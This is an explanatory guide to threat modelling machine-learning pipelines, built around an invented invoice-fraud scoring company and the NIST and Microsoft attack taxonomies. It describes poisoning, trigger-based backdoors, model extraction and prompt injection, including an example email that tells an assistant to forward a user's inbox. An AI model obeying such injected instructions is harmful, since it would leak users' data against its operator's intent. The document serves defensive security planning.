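# Threat modelling for machine-learning pipelines: finding and ranking attacks through data suppliers and public model APIs

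## What threat modelling is and why machine learning changes it

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, before anyone attacks a system, how an attack could happen and which defences to build first. The resulting threat model is a written account of what the system must protect, who could attack it and how, and what its owners will do about it. The practice developed in software security and now also has to cover machine-learning pipelines, the chains of steps that turn collected data into a model that answers requests. Outsiders can change such a model through the data they supply, and they can copy it or make it give wrong answers through an interface they are allowed to use.

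People model threats informally all the time. *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a University of Wisconsin–Madison course text, gives the example of a traveller who lives 150 miles from Chicago's O'Hare airport and has a Monday evening flight. Traffic, roadworks, a flat tyre, bad weather or a long security queue could each delay the trip, so the traveller leaves five hours ahead. Five hours would not cover all of those delays at once, but that combination is unlikely, and leaving earlier would waste time at the airport. The remaining chance of missing the flight is the residual risk, which is the risk left after the chosen defences are in place.

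Threat modelling starts from a diagram of one particular system, whereas a general risk assessment can start from any list of worries. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), illustrates the difference with a wedding. A couple can consider what might spoil the day without mapping the venues, vendors and invitation software, but a threat model ties its threats to components on a diagram. The guide's editors have found that the diagram is often the most critical part of the document.

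### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and now runs a consultancy in the field, organises the work around four questions. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he says the wording took from 2006 to 2014 to settle and warns against rephrasing it.

1. *What are we working on?* The team draws the system, often as a data-flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Shostack avoids "building" because that word invites a team to reopen everything it has already built, when changes are cheapest in the part still under way.
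2. *What can go wrong?* The plain wording lets executives and engineers answer together, without first arguing over what counts as a threat.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Asking "how will we fix it?" would hide the last two options.
4. *Did we do a good job?* Shostack means both "were we effective?" and "were we efficient?"

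Shostack and other practitioners wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto. The fourth question in its *What is threat modeling?* is whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack acknowledges that this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from long-term improvement.

### The basic vocabulary

An asset is anything worth protecting, such as the customer database of an online shop. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, define a threat as a possible event with an undesirable effect on the system, a vulnerability as the characteristic that makes the event possible, and an attack as what a malicious intruder does to cause that event. In one of their examples, the threat is that a bank account is debited twice, the vulnerability is that the server does not check the sequence of messages, and the attack is to record the first debit message and send it again.

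An entry point is any place where a system takes in something an outsider controls or sends something to outsiders. A login form is an entry point, and so is a file that the program opens. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* lists file and registry entry points alongside network ones.

A system's attack surface is all of its entry points. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A shop that removes an unused administration page from its website shrinks its attack surface. Because the definition includes extracting data, a page that only displays answers is part of the surface, just like one that accepts uploads.

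A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram where data or commands pass between parties that do not control each other. One example is the line between the public internet and a company's private network. According to course notes from Tufts University, calls across such a line often need authentication (a check of who is calling) and authorisation (a check of what that caller may do).

To identify what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types from a paper by Kohnfelder and Garg. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each type with the security property it violates. It also reports that Microsoft used to ask its developers to brainstorm threats and found that they did much better with some structure.

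| Threat type | Property it violates | Example from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A web page imitates the log-on screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a packet as it crosses the office network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user deletes a file and denies it, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A company's customer list appears on a public website |
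| Denial of service | Availability | A single packet ties up the processor for seconds |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user with a limited account becomes an administrator |

Real attacks often combine several of the threats in the table. An intruder might spoof an employee's identity, read private files, and then tamper with the security log so that nobody can trace the theft.

### From Microsoft's products to machine learning

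Kohnfelder and Garg wrote their paper for colleagues, and it appeared in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, it was not public for over a decade. The method became established inside the company. Microsoft formally rolled out the Security Development Lifecycle, its set of mandatory security processes, in 2004, with threat models as one component (Shostack, 2008, talk). *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a version for non-experts, who drew a data-flow diagram and applied STRIDE to each element in turn.

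*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, November 2019) extended threat modelling to machine learning. It adds review questions and a catalogue of attacks to Microsoft's existing process so that security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlap, can discuss attacks without learning each other's trade. It calls traditional defences "more important than ever", since an intruder who can already log in to the training server has little need for subtler attacks.

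### The stages of a pipeline

To build an email spam filter, for example, a company first collects a large store of messages, and people label each one as spam or legitimate. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, until its verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. The company evaluates the trained model on messages not used in training and releases that version if the scores are good enough. Serving means running the released model on live email and returning verdicts. The company then collects feedback when users press "not spam", and their corrections may go into the next round of training. A customer whose corrections are used this way is also a data supplier, an outside party that provides data or labels.

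Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use a coarser division, into a training stage and a deployment stage, in the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They add that with generative models, which produce text, images or other content, several organisations often share the work, with one gathering the data, another training the model and a third building a product on it. Each handover adds a trust boundary to the diagram.

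Six families of attack recur across these stages:

- Poisoning changes a model's behaviour by inserting or altering training data. A spammer who tricks the labellers into marking his messages as legitimate is poisoning the filter. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more widely, to include direct changes to the model or its training process.
- A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, for instance an odd phrase that gets any message past the filter.
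- Evasion means crafting an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong answer, as when a spammer rewords a message until it gets through.
- Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction against its operator's intent. An email might contain a line telling an automated assistant to forward the whole inbox.
- Model extraction recovers a model's parameters or function from its answers to queries.
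- Membership inference works out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If all the records came from a cancer clinic, the answer can reveal a diagnosis.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008.

### A data supplier has some of a programmer's power

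In ordinary software, programmers write the rules and outsiders provide the data they process. A customer who types a strange address into an order form may expose a bug but does not change the form's code. In machine learning, the training examples largely determine the rules, so whoever provides examples can influence what the model does.

A data supplier has only some of a programmer's power. The supplier usually controls a fraction of the training data, so the rest of the data also influences the model, and the supplier cannot choose the training algorithm. But a poisoned record can be harder to spot than a malicious code change. A colleague can read and question a programmer's few lines of code, while a poisoned record is one row among perhaps millions and may look normal. In the variant that Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels.

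Marshall and colleagues conclude that a team should assume an attacker has compromised both its training data and the provider of that data. In one scenario, a company trains a model on oil-futures prices from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the website can feed the model any figures he likes without touching the company's own systems. In another scenario, the attacker needs no break-in. He submits a legitimate antivirus program as a malware sample, so that a malware detector learns to flag the program and customers' machines stop using it.

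Marshall and colleagues presented this as a new way of viewing trust boundaries, but Shostack doubted that it was new. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), he replied that a careful analyst would always have drawn the source of the training data and the boundary around it. He seems right about the diagrams, but training data differs from ordinary data because the usual checks, such as whether a price is well formed and comes from the expected server, do not show what a model will learn from it.

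Shostack's own sketches illustrate the gap. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, includes his drawing of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter. He doubts that the sketch captures exactly how the material reached the model, but he wanted it to show that there was no process for checking data quality between Twitter and the model.

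### Many attacks use only permitted queries

Authentication and authorisation block people without permission, but they do little against a customer with a valid account who sends well-formed requests and keeps the answers. Shostack's chart defines information disclosure as exposing information to someone "not authorized to see it", but this customer is authorised to see each answer. The harm comes from what many answers reveal together, or from the one input among thousands that the model gets wrong.

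Marshall and colleagues observed in 2019 that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to a public API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model and receive its outputs. They write that an attacker can steal a model by "legitimately querying the model". Vassilev and colleagues likewise regard black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, as the most practical kind, since they rely on interfaces that exist for normal use. Authentication lets the operator identify the account that sent the queries and limit or close it, but it doesn't show whether the account belongs to a customer with a large workload or to someone copying the model.

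The access an attack needs depends on the system around the model. A companion document to the 2019 guidance described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a diagnostic model classifies a normal scan as abnormal, and stated that this takes no special privileges. Shostack objected that the attacker would need privileges to put the altered image back into the hospital's image store, and that altering it is ordinary tampering. He is right about the hospital, but his objection doesn't apply to a public API, where customers are entitled to write their own inputs and can submit them without breaking into anything.

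With language models, the attacker may not need an account either. Vassilev and colleagues point out that these models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and compare the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Anyone who can email a user whose assistant reads the inbox can add text to the model's input.

In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg were already telling product teams that they could reasonably leave many denial-of-service threats unaddressed, provided they identified them and gave reasons. Microsoft therefore overstates the contrast in a more recent post, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, when it argues that AI systems call for limiting the damage of a failure, whereas traditional threat modelling assumed that teams could mitigate risks completely. A more solid difference is that defences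 for machine learning are harder to vouch for. Much of modern cryptography comes with formal proofs of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so most defences rest on having worked in tests so far, and a new attack can undo them.

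## How to draw the pipeline and list its entry points

Shostack's first question, *What are we working on?*, needs a more exact answer for a machine-learning pipeline than a sketch of servers and databases. The team lists its assets, draws the data-flow diagram, marks the trust boundaries, and records everything that crosses a boundary in a table of entry points.

Some evidence suggests that the diagram is worth the effort. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students six questions about a small web application. Each student worked once from the code and a short description, and once, on a similar application, with a data-flow diagram as well. With the diagram, the average score rose from 4.79 to 6.75 out of 9, and the students took about as long. Scores doubled on naming one service's outgoing connections,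 the task closest to listing entry points. But the students received finished diagrams, so the study did not measure how much a team gains from drawing its own, or how much a wrong diagram harms the analysis.

### The procedure

The asset list comes first because it helps the team decide what to draw. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends writing down what the system does and who uses it, then its assets, including intangible ones such as customer trust. *From Models to Services* (2026) has a fuller list for companies that serve a model to customers. It includes the weights and output settings, the training data, and the prompts, uploaded files, conversation histories and outputs that accumulate as customers use the service. Microsoft's post on AI risk warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as correctness. In a fraud detector, the correctness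 of its scores may be the most valuable asset.

A data-flow diagram needs only a few shapes. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes a convention in which a rectangle is an outside party, a circle is a process, two parallel lines are a data store, an arrow is a flow and a dashed line is a trust boundary. Microsoft recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. The W3C guide suggests drawing the flows first and then adding the boundaries. If no boundary appears, the team should ask whether everything in the diagram has the same privileges and owner, or whether something is missing.

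Two boundaries are easy to overlook in a machine-learning pipeline. One separates the company from the suppliers of its data, models and libraries. The other is inside a language model's input and separates the developer's instructions, the user's words and outside material such as a web page. According to *From Models to Services*, current models have no point where that second boundary can be enforced. It still belongs on the diagram, so that the team can see that its checks have to go before or after the model.

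The table comes last. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* contains a training example with one row per flow, giving the elements at both ends, the boundary between them and details such as the credentials that pass. For a machine-learning pipeline, each row should answer five questions:

- Who controls the crossing?
- What passes through it?
- How often?
- Which stage of the pipeline does it reach?
- How could the company revoke it?

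The stage matters because data that reaches training can affect every later answer, while a request to the finished model usually affects only the answer to that request. How often inputs arrive determines whether a person could inspect them. Revocation should have its own column because closing a supplier's account does not remove what the model has already learned from that supplier.

Microsoft advises setting aside at least two hours for the threat-modelling meeting and expects participants to spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works. It suggests inviting developers, testers, product owners and security staff. A machine-learning team should also invite whoever buys the data, because a purchase contract may be the only document that names the source.

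### An invented company and its table

This example uses an invented company and invented numbers. The company sells a service that checks invoices for fraud. A customer sends an invoice through the public API and gets back a short written explanation and a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means fraud is more likely.

The company downloaded a language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 2,000,000 labelled invoices. Supplier A provides 1,200,000 (60%). Reseller B provides 600,000 (30%), which it buys from businesses that the company has never dealt with. The other 200,000 (10%) are corrections that customers send through the API when they think a score was wrong. Firm C labels the invoices from A and B, and customers label their own corrections. Another company's hosted model writes the explanations. The service has 4,000 customers and handles 30 million requests a month,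 an average of 7,500 per customer. The company retrains the model monthly.

In the text version of the diagram below, round brackets mark a process, equals signs mark a data store, and a vertical bar marks a trust boundary.

```
supplier A, reseller B --invoices--> | =invoice store=
=invoice store= --invoices--> | firm C --labels--> | =invoice store=
customers --corrections--> | =invoice store=
model publisher --base model--> | (monthly training)
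=invoice store= --> (monthly training) --> (evaluation) --> (scoring)
customers --invoice--> | (scoring) --score, explanation--> | customers
(scoring) --invoice, score--> | hosted model --explanation--> | (scoring)
(scoring) --invoices, scores--> =request log=
```

The full table has twelve rows, some of which do not appear in the diagram. All its contents are invented.

| Crossing | Who controls it | What passes | How often | Stage it reaches | How to revoke it |
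|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's data | Supplier A | 1,200,000 invoices | Monthly delivery | Training | Stop deliveries, remove A's records, retrain on the other 800,000 |
| Reseller B's data | B and its unnamed sources | 600,000 invoices | Monthly delivery | Training | Stop deliveries, remove B's records, retrain on the other 1,400,000 |
| Labelling | Firm C and its staff | Invoices out, 1,800,000 labels back | Monthly batch | Training | End C's access, relabel elsewhere, retrain |
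| Corrections | Customers | 200,000 invoices with the customer's verdict | Daily | Training | Close the account, remove its corrections, retrain |
| Test invoices | A, B and C | Labelled invoices kept out of training | Monthly | Evaluation | Replace them with invoices the company collects and labels itself |
| Base model | Its publisher and the download site | Model weights | At each change of base model | Training and serving | Choose another model and repeat the fine-tuning |
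| Software libraries | Their maintainers | Code | At each update | Every stage | Return to an earlier version and rebuild |
| Scoring requests | Customers and whoever wrote the invoice | 30 million invoices a month | Continuously | Serving | Close the account |
| Answers | Customers, once they receive them | Scores and explanations | Continuously | Leaves from serving | Close the account; past answers stay with the customer |
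| Explanation service | The hosted model's provider | Invoice and score out, explanation back | Continuously | Serving | Return scores alone; text already sent stays with the provider |
| Request log | Customers, through what they send | Copies of invoices and scores | Continuously | None yet; training if engineers reuse it | Delete the entries |
| Earlier API version | Customers with old keys | Invoices in, scores out | Unknown until someone checks the traffic | Serving | Shut it down |

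Firm C decides 90% of the labels, a larger share of the training material than supplier A controls, so it counts as an entry point even though it is a contractor that provides no invoices. Customers control several rows, so one account can query the model, keep the answers and send corrections that affect the next version.

The row for scoring requests lists a party that has no account. A customer forwards an invoice, but the business that issued it wrote the text. If that business is the fraudster, its words reach both the scoring model and the hosted model that writes the explanation, and closing the customer's account would punish the victim.

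The last column also shows how much work revocation takes. The company can close an API account in minutes, but to remove reseller B it must find 600,000 records and retrain the model. It can find them only if each record carries its provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it since. Without provenance, the company would have to discard the whole store or keep using a model it no longer trusts.

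### Microsoft's 2019 review questions

The 2019 guidance by Marshall and colleagues lists many questions for a security review. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* still directs teams to this guidance when they build generative AI applications that handle sensitive data. The questions most relevant to the table concern data providers, customers who supply training data, partners who resell access, and revocation.

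Marshall and colleagues want a team to say why it uses each data provider and how it checks that the provider is trustworthy. They also ask whether an online data source can report a compromise to the people who use its feed. The invented company's supplier A could promise in its contract to report a break-in within a day. Reseller B could sign the same promise, but it would know of a break-in at one of its sources only if that source told it. The company should therefore ask B for the names of its sources or treat all 600,000 invoices as coming from strangers.

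The team can also ask how it would attack its own sources of training data to harm a competitor. This works well in a meeting because it makes people look for the easiest route. A fraudster who wanted to influence the invented company's model could set up a small business and sell invoices to reseller B, or become a customer and send corrections. Breaking into supplier A would probably not be his first step.

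The guidance has separate questions for customers who supply training data, about how the team secures that data and what happens if the data is malicious and the service itself is the target. The invented company's 200,000 corrections average 50 per customer, but one account could have sent 20,000, so the company needs a count for each account before it can answer. The guidance also covers what a false positive and a false negative look like, so the company needs to know the consequences of each. Here a false negative lets a customer pay a fraudster, while a false positive delays payment to an honest business.

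Partners who resell access are harder to see. Marshall and colleagues ask whether an authenticated partner could act as a "presentation layer" by putting its own product in front of the model. In their example, an unscrupulous partner builds a deepfake tool on a facial-recognition API. They acknowledge that it can be hard to decide which uses are inappropriate. One of the invented company's 4,000 customers might be an accounting-software firm that forwards invoices for 900 clients of its own. The company would see one busy account and could not tell whether one of those clients was misusing the service. Closing the account to stop one client would also cut off the other 899. If the company required the partner to attach a client identifier to each request, it could block one client at a time.

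The guidance includes questions about whether the team can withdraw a partner's access promptly, how it would recover from malicious use, and whether it can isolate poisoned records, retrain the affected models or return to an earlier version. The invented company retrains monthly, so a bad correction that arrives the day after a training run can't affect a score for about a month. If nobody finds it before the next run, the company has to go back to the previous month's model or pay for an extra run.

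A team could answer "yes" to most of these questions without checking anything. The questions would be more useful if they required proof, such as when the company last closed a test account and how long requests kept working afterwards. The list also has gaps for a company like this one. For instance, one question covers sending training data to an outside machine-learning provider, but the invented company sends its provider live customer invoices. The explanation service therefore needs its own row even if the answer to that question is "no".

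### Husky AI and its 96 threats

Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* sets out a threat model for Husky AI, a small image classifier that decides whether a picture shows a husky. The author, a security researcher, built the classifier and wanted a list of attacks to try on it. The diagram, made with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, shows how the parts of the pipeline connect. The core assets are the training and validation images, the public web API, the stored model, the notebook that holds the training code, a key for the Bing image search that supplied the pictures, and the remote-login keys.

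From this diagram the tool generated 96 threats. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) explains that such tools derive threats from fixed libraries, so a list tends to grow with the number of shapes in the diagram, whether or not each threat matters. Embrace the Red reports that engineers commonly complain about the noise in these lists and the time needed to review them. It describes the Husky AI list as repetitive but useful for raising issues that people forget.

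The author then selected nine threats to turn into attacks. Three are ways of searching for pictures that the model gets wrong. The other six are:

- reading the model file
- altering it
- denying having altered it
- poisoning a software library
- tampering with stored images
- planting a backdoor in the notebook

The author cut the 96 to nine by choosing the most interesting from a machine-learning point of view, not by ranking them by risk. A company that copied the method would also have to deal with the ordinary threats the author set aside, such as stolen login keys.

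An appendix lists 19 threats to Husky AI and the state of the defence against each. The author accepts the risk that someone reads the model file, and would have published the weights if not for an upload limit. There is no defence yet against repeated queries that search for the model's mistakes, though limiting the request rate would help. The author marks mislabelled uploads from users "N/A" because Husky AI does not learn from its users. The invented invoice company does learn from its users, so this should be one of the first threats it examines.

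The published list also omits an attacker who posts misleading pictures on the public web, where Bing could find them and pass them on. It does cover attackers who alter pictures on their way from Microsoft's servers or on disk. An encrypted connection confirms that the pictures came from Microsoft, but doesn't show who made them.

The W3C guide advises against presenting threats in large two-dimensional spreadsheets and recommends a short, well-ordered selection instead. A table of crossings is easier to keep short, because it grows only when the company adds a supplier, a customer route or a service. The team can start with the invented company's twelve rows and ask what could go wrong at each, then use a generated list to find anything the team missed.

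### What teams leave out

Diagrams often leave out the supplier's own suppliers, as in the Husky AI gap. *SoK* (2026), a paper on attackers who work together, separates the data owners, who hold the raw material, from the data provider, who gathers and processes it. Many diagrams show only the provider. A sign of this omission is an outside party that sends data but receives none, although everyone knows that it does not create the data itself. Reseller B is an obvious case. Supplier A is worth checking too, since a company that delivers 1,200,000 invoices probably did not issue them.

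A team that thinks of labels as a property of the data leaves the labelling firm off the diagram. The diagram then shows invoices flowing into a store called "labelled invoices", but no source for the labels. The team can find the missing source by picking one record labelled fraudulent and asking who decided that it was.

Evaluation data often has no arrow of its own on the diagram. In *SoK*, the same data provider produces both the training set and the evaluation set. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists attacks on testing data as well as training data. If supplier A's invoices share a misleading pattern, test invoices from supplier A will share it too, and the new model will pass the evaluation. An evaluation step with no outside source on the diagram is a reason to ask where its examples come from, as are scores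 that are unusually good on one supplier's data but ordinary elsewhere.

A pipeline diagram drawn as a straight line from data to customer leaves out feedback. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) includes a loop from the application back to the data, through which hostile feedback can enter training and carry problems from one version to the next. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, describes two forms of this feedback: users who rate bad answers highly, and production inputs that the owner later trains on. The straight line is wrong whenever a model changes after release and no arrow in the diagram explains why. In the invented company, only the corrections explain why the training set grows between deliveries from A and B.

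Logs are easy to forget because no customer asked for them. If a support engineer can look up an invoice that a customer sent last week, the system has a log store, even if the diagram doesn't show it. The store is an asset because it holds confidential invoices, and it also contains text that outsiders wrote. The risk changes if engineers decide to use the 30 million requests logged each month as training data, because every customer then becomes a data supplier, including those who never sent a correction.

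Retired endpoints, the old addresses of an API that should no longer accept requests, rarely appear in design documents, which describe the version the team means to run. They do show up in network traffic and in the list of keys that still work. An old version may lack the request limits of its replacement, or return more detail. Microsoft advises modelling the system as it truly operates, which the team can do by comparing the diagram with a month of traffic, the supplier contracts and the cloud bill. Any payment to a company missing from the diagram needs an explanation.

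### How detailed the diagram should be

Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram depth layers* sets out four levels of detail for data-flow diagrams. Every system needs level 0, which shows the major parts, and most need level 1, which has a diagram for each part. Level 2 shows the subparts of highly sensitive systems. Level 3 shows every process and is for critical systems or the kernel, the core of an operating system. According to Microsoft's *Layer 2*, each subpart diagram should fit on a single page.

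The W3C guide has a more practical test, which is to explain how the system works while pointing at the diagram. If the speaker has to describe important behaviour that the diagram doesn't show, the diagram is incomplete. If the group can't follow the diagram, it has too much on it and should be split into an overview and several smaller drawings. A system that takes longer to cover than Microsoft's two-hour meeting should be divided into separate sessions.

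The invented company needs an overview and perhaps three smaller diagrams. One would show an invoice's path from supplier to training run, with separate arrows for the text and the label. Another would show the path of a single customer request, including the exact text sent to the hosted model. Brauchler recommends treating a language model as a possible attacker and denying it access to anything an attacker should not have, so in the request diagram the hosted model should receive one invoice at a time and have no arrow to the invoice store.

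The third would cover the route the company's own software takes to its servers. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (Dhandapani, 2025) divides that route into stages that include source control, automated building and testing, storage of the finished packages, and deployment. Someone who can replace a file in that storage could swap the fraud model for another without altering any invoices. The overview needs only one box for this route, but without that box it would suggest that the model goes straight from training to customers.

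Even a detailed diagram shows what exists better than what is absent. Schneider and colleagues consider showing missing security features the hardest open problem with these diagrams. One workaround is to write the absence on the diagram. If nobody inspects reseller B's invoices before training, the arrow from B should carry the words "no check", so that readers don't assume there is one.

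## How to state what an attacker can do at each entry point

The table of entry points shows where outsiders can reach the pipeline. A row such as "scoring requests" doesn't yet tell the team what anyone could do there. For that, the team has to describe the attacker, and a useful description has four parts:

- The goal is what the attacker wants to happen.
- The capability is what the attacker can change, send or receive.
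- The knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and its data.
- The budget is what the attacker can spend in money, time, skill, queries and risk of getting caught.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) takes the first three parts from earlier research and argues for adding cost, because people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend.

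For models that output a label or a number, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three groups: making the service unavailable or useless, forcing particular wrong answers, and learning something private about the training data or the model. A fraudster usually wants particular wrong answers. If only his own invoices get low scores, the model's average accuracy barely changes and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

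### The six capabilities in the NIST taxonomy

In the March 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for such models:

- *Training data control*: the attacker can insert or modify some of the training examples.
- *Model control*: the attacker can change the model's parameters, for instance by planting a backdoor in a model that others download.
- *Testing data control*: the attacker can alter the inputs that the released model receives. "Testing" here refers to live use, not to the evaluation before release.
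- *Source code control*: the attacker can change the code of the learning algorithm or of a library it uses.
- *Query access*: the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its predictions, with or without confidence scores.
- *Label limit*: the attacker cannot choose the labels on the examples he poisons.

A team should record the label limit, which means that an attacker can't set the labels, as a yes or no beside training data control. At the invented invoice company, the limit applies to supplier A because A delivers invoices but firm C labels them. It doesn't apply to customers, because their corrections include labels. One false correction may therefore do more damage than one odd invoice from A.

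According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because the attacker has to plant a trigger during training and present it at testing. A supplier who plants a trigger in the invented company's data therefore also has to get an invoice scored, which is easy here because any business can send an invoice to one of the company's customers.

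### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the interface returns. A *gray-box* attacker is anywhere in between, for example knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters, or having data similar to the training data.

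The invented company has never published its model, but it fine-tuned that model from one anyone can download, so its customers may not be purely black-box attackers. A customer who learns which language model the company started from can study the original weights, although he still lacks the fine-tuned version. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attack strings found on open models also work on closed ones, so attacks he develops on the original might work on the company's model too.

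An attacker can also learn more during an attack. Model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because a good copy of the model lets the attacker plan attacks that need white-box or gray-box knowledge. The description should therefore state what the attacker knows at the start and what he could learn from his access.

### What changes with generative models

For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues give a shorter list of four capabilities. They keep training data control, model control and query access, and add *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. Prompt injection through an email or a web page relies on resource control.

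They also add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting past the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. Model control is also easier to obtain because some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API and others publish the weights. Query access varies more too. One API may return only text, while another also returns the probability of each word and lets the caller adjust how random the output is.

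The invented company needs both lists because its scoring model outputs a number and the hosted model outputs text. An invoice is a live input to the scoring model and a resource for the hosted model, so whoever writes the invoice has a capability against both models.

### The invented company's twelve rows

This table assigns capabilities to each crossing from the previous section. All the figures are invented.

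| Crossing | Capability | What limits or extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's data | Training data control, 60% | Label limit applies |
| Reseller B's data | Training data control, 30% | Label limit applies; each of B's sources has an unknown share |
| Labelling | Training data control, labels only | Covers 1,800,000 labels but no invoice text |
| Corrections | Training data control, 10% across all customers | No label limit; no cap on one account's share |
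| Test invoices | None of the six | Can let a bad model pass its evaluation |
| Base model | Model control | Ends when the company starts fine-tuning |
| Software libraries | Source code control | Reaches every stage |
| Scoring requests | Testing data control and resource control; query access for customers | The invoice's issuer may learn only whether the customer paid |
| Answers | The receiving half of query access | A score from 0 to 1 reveals more than "pass" or "fail" |
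| Explanation service | Model control over the hosted model | The provider also sees every invoice and its score |
| Request log | None yet | Becomes training data control if engineers reuse the log |
| Earlier API version | Testing data control and query access | May lack the current request limits |

A team shouldn't simply copy the NIST list, as the test invoices show. Someone who supplies these invoices can't change the model but can hide a change someone else has made. A team that misreads "testing data control" as control of these invoices would put that capability in this row and might then overlook it in the row for scoring requests.

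The explanation provider is unusual because it sees pairs of inputs and scores without sending a query. Grosse and colleagues point out that research on model stealing has mostly studied attackers who choose their own queries, and ask for more work on attackers who can only watch.

### Who the attacker could be

A capability belongs to a row, but goals and budgets belong to people, and several kinds of people could stand behind the same row.

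A malicious supplier can alter the data it delivers for as long as the contract lasts. If supplier A wanted to bias the model, it could spread its changes over many monthly deliveries and answer every security questionnaire falsely. The company would therefore have to check the data itself. Supplier A mainly risks losing the contract, so a supplier that earns little from the company has less to lose.

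If A is honest but hacked, the intruder can alter the same 1,200,000 invoices, perhaps only until someone notices. A would then want to help by reporting the break-in and comparing its deliveries with older copies. A digital signature on each delivery would expose changes made on the way to the company, but not changes made inside A's systems before signing.

The careless supplier has no goal. It might send the same batch twice or mix up two currencies. Such mistakes still belong in the threat model because Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat covers any event with an undesirable effect. A check that catches a careless mistake will probably catch it again next month, whereas a malicious supplier may look for a way around the check. Carelessness also gives capabilities to attackers, as when reseller B buys invoices from a fraudster's small business.

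"Insider" is too broad without a job title. An engineer at the invented company may be able to read the weights and change the training code. A labeller at firm C sees only the invoices on his screen and controls only his own labels. If C employs 60 labellers, each decides about 30,000 labels, or 1.5% of the training set.

A rival firm can pay for accounts, hire specialists and wait for months. Its likely goal is a cheap copy of the model, perhaps made by training its own model on the service's answers (distillation). It can also be identified and has assets to lose in a lawsuit, which may rule out a break-in or open sabotage.

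The criminal customer holds a valid account, so he can send invoices, see the scores and submit corrections. His budget depends on how much a successful fraud would bring in. Losing an account matters little to him if he opened it under a stolen identity. By contrast, a fraudster who only sends an invoice to one of the company's customers never sees a score.

### Threat statements that a team can test

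The team can now combine the parts into one sentence: someone who controls X, knows Y and has resources Z can achieve W. The sentence should be precise enough for an experiment to disprove. It leaves out how likely anyone is to try the attack, which the team estimates when it ranks the threats.

For the corrections row, a vague version would be "A malicious user could poison the model with false corrections." The invented company's team might agree and then dismiss the threat because the average customer sends only 50 corrections, wrongly assuming that an attacker would send no more than that. A testable version, again with invented numbers, is:

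If an attacker controls one customer account, knows that the company retrains monthly and can send 2,000 false corrections, they can cut the model's scores for one chosen business's fraudulent invoices from above 0.8 to below 0.2 at the next retraining.

The team can add 2,000 such corrections (0.1% of the training set) to a copy of the training data, retrain the model, and score fraudulent invoices held out of training. If the attack fails, the team can try 20,000, or 1%. The results would suggest where to cap each account's corrections.

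For scoring requests, the vague version might be "An attacker could query the API until a false invoice gets through." It suggests a limit on requests per account. But it assumes that the attacker has an account, when he may be the business that issued the invoice. The testable version names him:

> An attacker controls the text of invoices sent to one customer and can make ten attempts. They know which base model the company uses but never see a score. With this access and knowledge, they can get a false invoice scored below 0.3.

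To test this, the company could give a colleague the public base model and ten attempts, but no scores. A request limit would not change the result. The criminal customer does see scores, and a request limit might slow them down, so the team should write a separate sentence for that attacker.

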